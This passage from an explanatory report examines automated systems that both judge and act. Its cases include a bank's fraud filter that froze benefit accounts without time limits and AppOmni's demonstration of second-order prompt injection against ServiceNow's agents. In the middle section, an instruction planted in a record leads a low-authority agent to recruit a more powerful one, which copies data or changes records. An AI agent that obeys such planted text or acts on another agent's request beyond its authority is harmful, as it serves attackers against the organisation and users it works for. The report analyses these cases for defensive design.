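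The filter combined a judgement, a refusal and a block. The bank also used it to undo earlier human decisions. The bank ran the filter on claims from the previous six months and reversed permanent credits in more than 11,000 cases that it had already investigated and paid.

Some people spent months without their benefits. According to the regulator, some missed bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of their car. The automatic freeze had no time limit, and the bank had stopped having someone check the claims. A freeze might have been defensible if it had lasted only a day or two while someone checked the claim.

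Customers also had no practical way to get a freeze lifted. In California the bank generally told them to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which had answered and resolved only 1 per cent of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank had not warned the department about the freezes. It made exceptions only for people whose complaint reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

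In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks that it lifted once customers had verified their identity with the bank itself. The filter still rejected claims automatically until June, but an honest customer could now regain access to the rest of the money. The bank did not need better fraud detection to make this change. For a bank with AI agents, this suggests that the process for lifting a hold deserves as much design work as the decision to impose one.

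#### Whether review was feasible

Human approval would probably have prevented much of this harm if the reviewers had done what the bank's investigators did before. The bank had considered that option, but acknowledged in an internal presentation in September 2020 that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

A rough calculation makes this doubtful. At half an hour per review, 100,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, or about 35 full-time employees over the 36 weeks in which the filter ran. At two hours per review, the work would take about 140 employees. A bank with $2.5 trillion in assets seems able to afford either number, although the claims came in a surge and trained investigators may have been scarce.

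The bank could also have divided the powers without reviewing everything at once. Under the authority table's rule for holds, the filter could have frozen a suspicious account briefly, with each freeze ending on a fixed date unless an employee found a reason to continue it. More criminals would have got through, but a slow review would have led to the bank losing money rather than customers losing their homes.

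Two US regulators fined the bank $225 million in total. In December 2023, the CFPB alleged that a Minneapolis-based bank had similarly wrongly frozen the accounts of tens of thousands of people on unemployment benefits. That bank had widened its criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*. Employees may have applied those criteria, so this case is weaker evidence about automation. Still, it suggests that a hurried response to fraud can lead to mass freezes whether or not software makes the decisions.

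### Agents that can recruit other agents

In Michigan and at Bank of America, managers decided to combine the power to judge with the power to act. With AI agents, a default setting can combine them instead. A well-documented example comes from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage internal work such as IT requests. Its Now Assist platform lets AI agents find one another and ask each other for help.

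The security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker leaves an instruction in a record that an agent will later read while doing a harmless task for someone else. Even if that agent has very little authority, it can enlist a second agent with more, which carries out the instruction. An attacker could use this method to copy confidential data, change records or gain further access, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025). AppOmni found that the attack could work even with the platform's protection features turned on.

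The second agent is a confused deputy, because it uses its own valid permission to carry out an attacker's request. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* compares the result to a malicious employee, but the agent might be more like an honest employee who does whatever a colleague asks without checking who asked the colleague.

If the furniture maker's bank ran its agents this way, its authority table would be wrong from the start. The table would say that the retrieval agent can only read and write evidence, but a sentence in a forged contract could lead that agent to call the execution agent and so gain the power to release a payment. An employee who inspected the retrieval agent's own permissions would not see the problem.

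Aaron Costello, who leads this research at AppOmni, said that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. Bug fixes might therefore not change this behaviour. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow patched a separate flaw in its agent software, found through AppOmni's research, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited that flaw.

AppOmni's finding comes from a researcher's demonstration, so it involved no victims and did not measure how often the attack would succeed against a real company. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, but any customer can check the underlying claim by looking at which agents can call one another.

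AppOmni recommends supervised execution, in which a person approves an agent's actions, and separate duties for different agents. Approval would probably stop some of these attacks, but the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment let many unsafe requests through, and here the dangerous request would come from a trusted agent. Separating the agents does not depend on anyone's attention. If the retrieval agent cannot communicate with the execution agent, it cannot pass on the instruction in the contract.

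### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases came to light because something had gone badly wrong. They cannot tell a bank how often systems that both judge and act do so without incident. Let N be the number of such systems in use, r the share that cause serious harm, and d the chance that serious harm becomes public. The expected number of public cases is then

N × r × d

Only the number of public cases is known. Four public cases could mean that 8 out of 20 systems failed, a rate of 40 per cent, and half of the failures came to light. They could equally mean that 40 out of 20,000 failed, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and a tenth came to light.

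Larger collections of incidents, such as the one in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, also cannot show what share of automatically approved sessions went wrong, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The cases also lack a fair comparison with human decisions. Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the unemployment agency decisions they reviewed in the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped finding fraud automatically. People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who do not, and some of the decisions probably dated from the MiDAS period. But the figure is too high to treat the agency's staff as a standard of accuracy.

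Public cases are especially poor evidence about missed crimes. The people harmed by MiDAS, Robodebt and the fraud filter knew they had lost money, and many complained, sued or contacted a politician. If a bank's agent wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer, the launderer will not complain, and the victims of the original crime may never learn that the alert existed.
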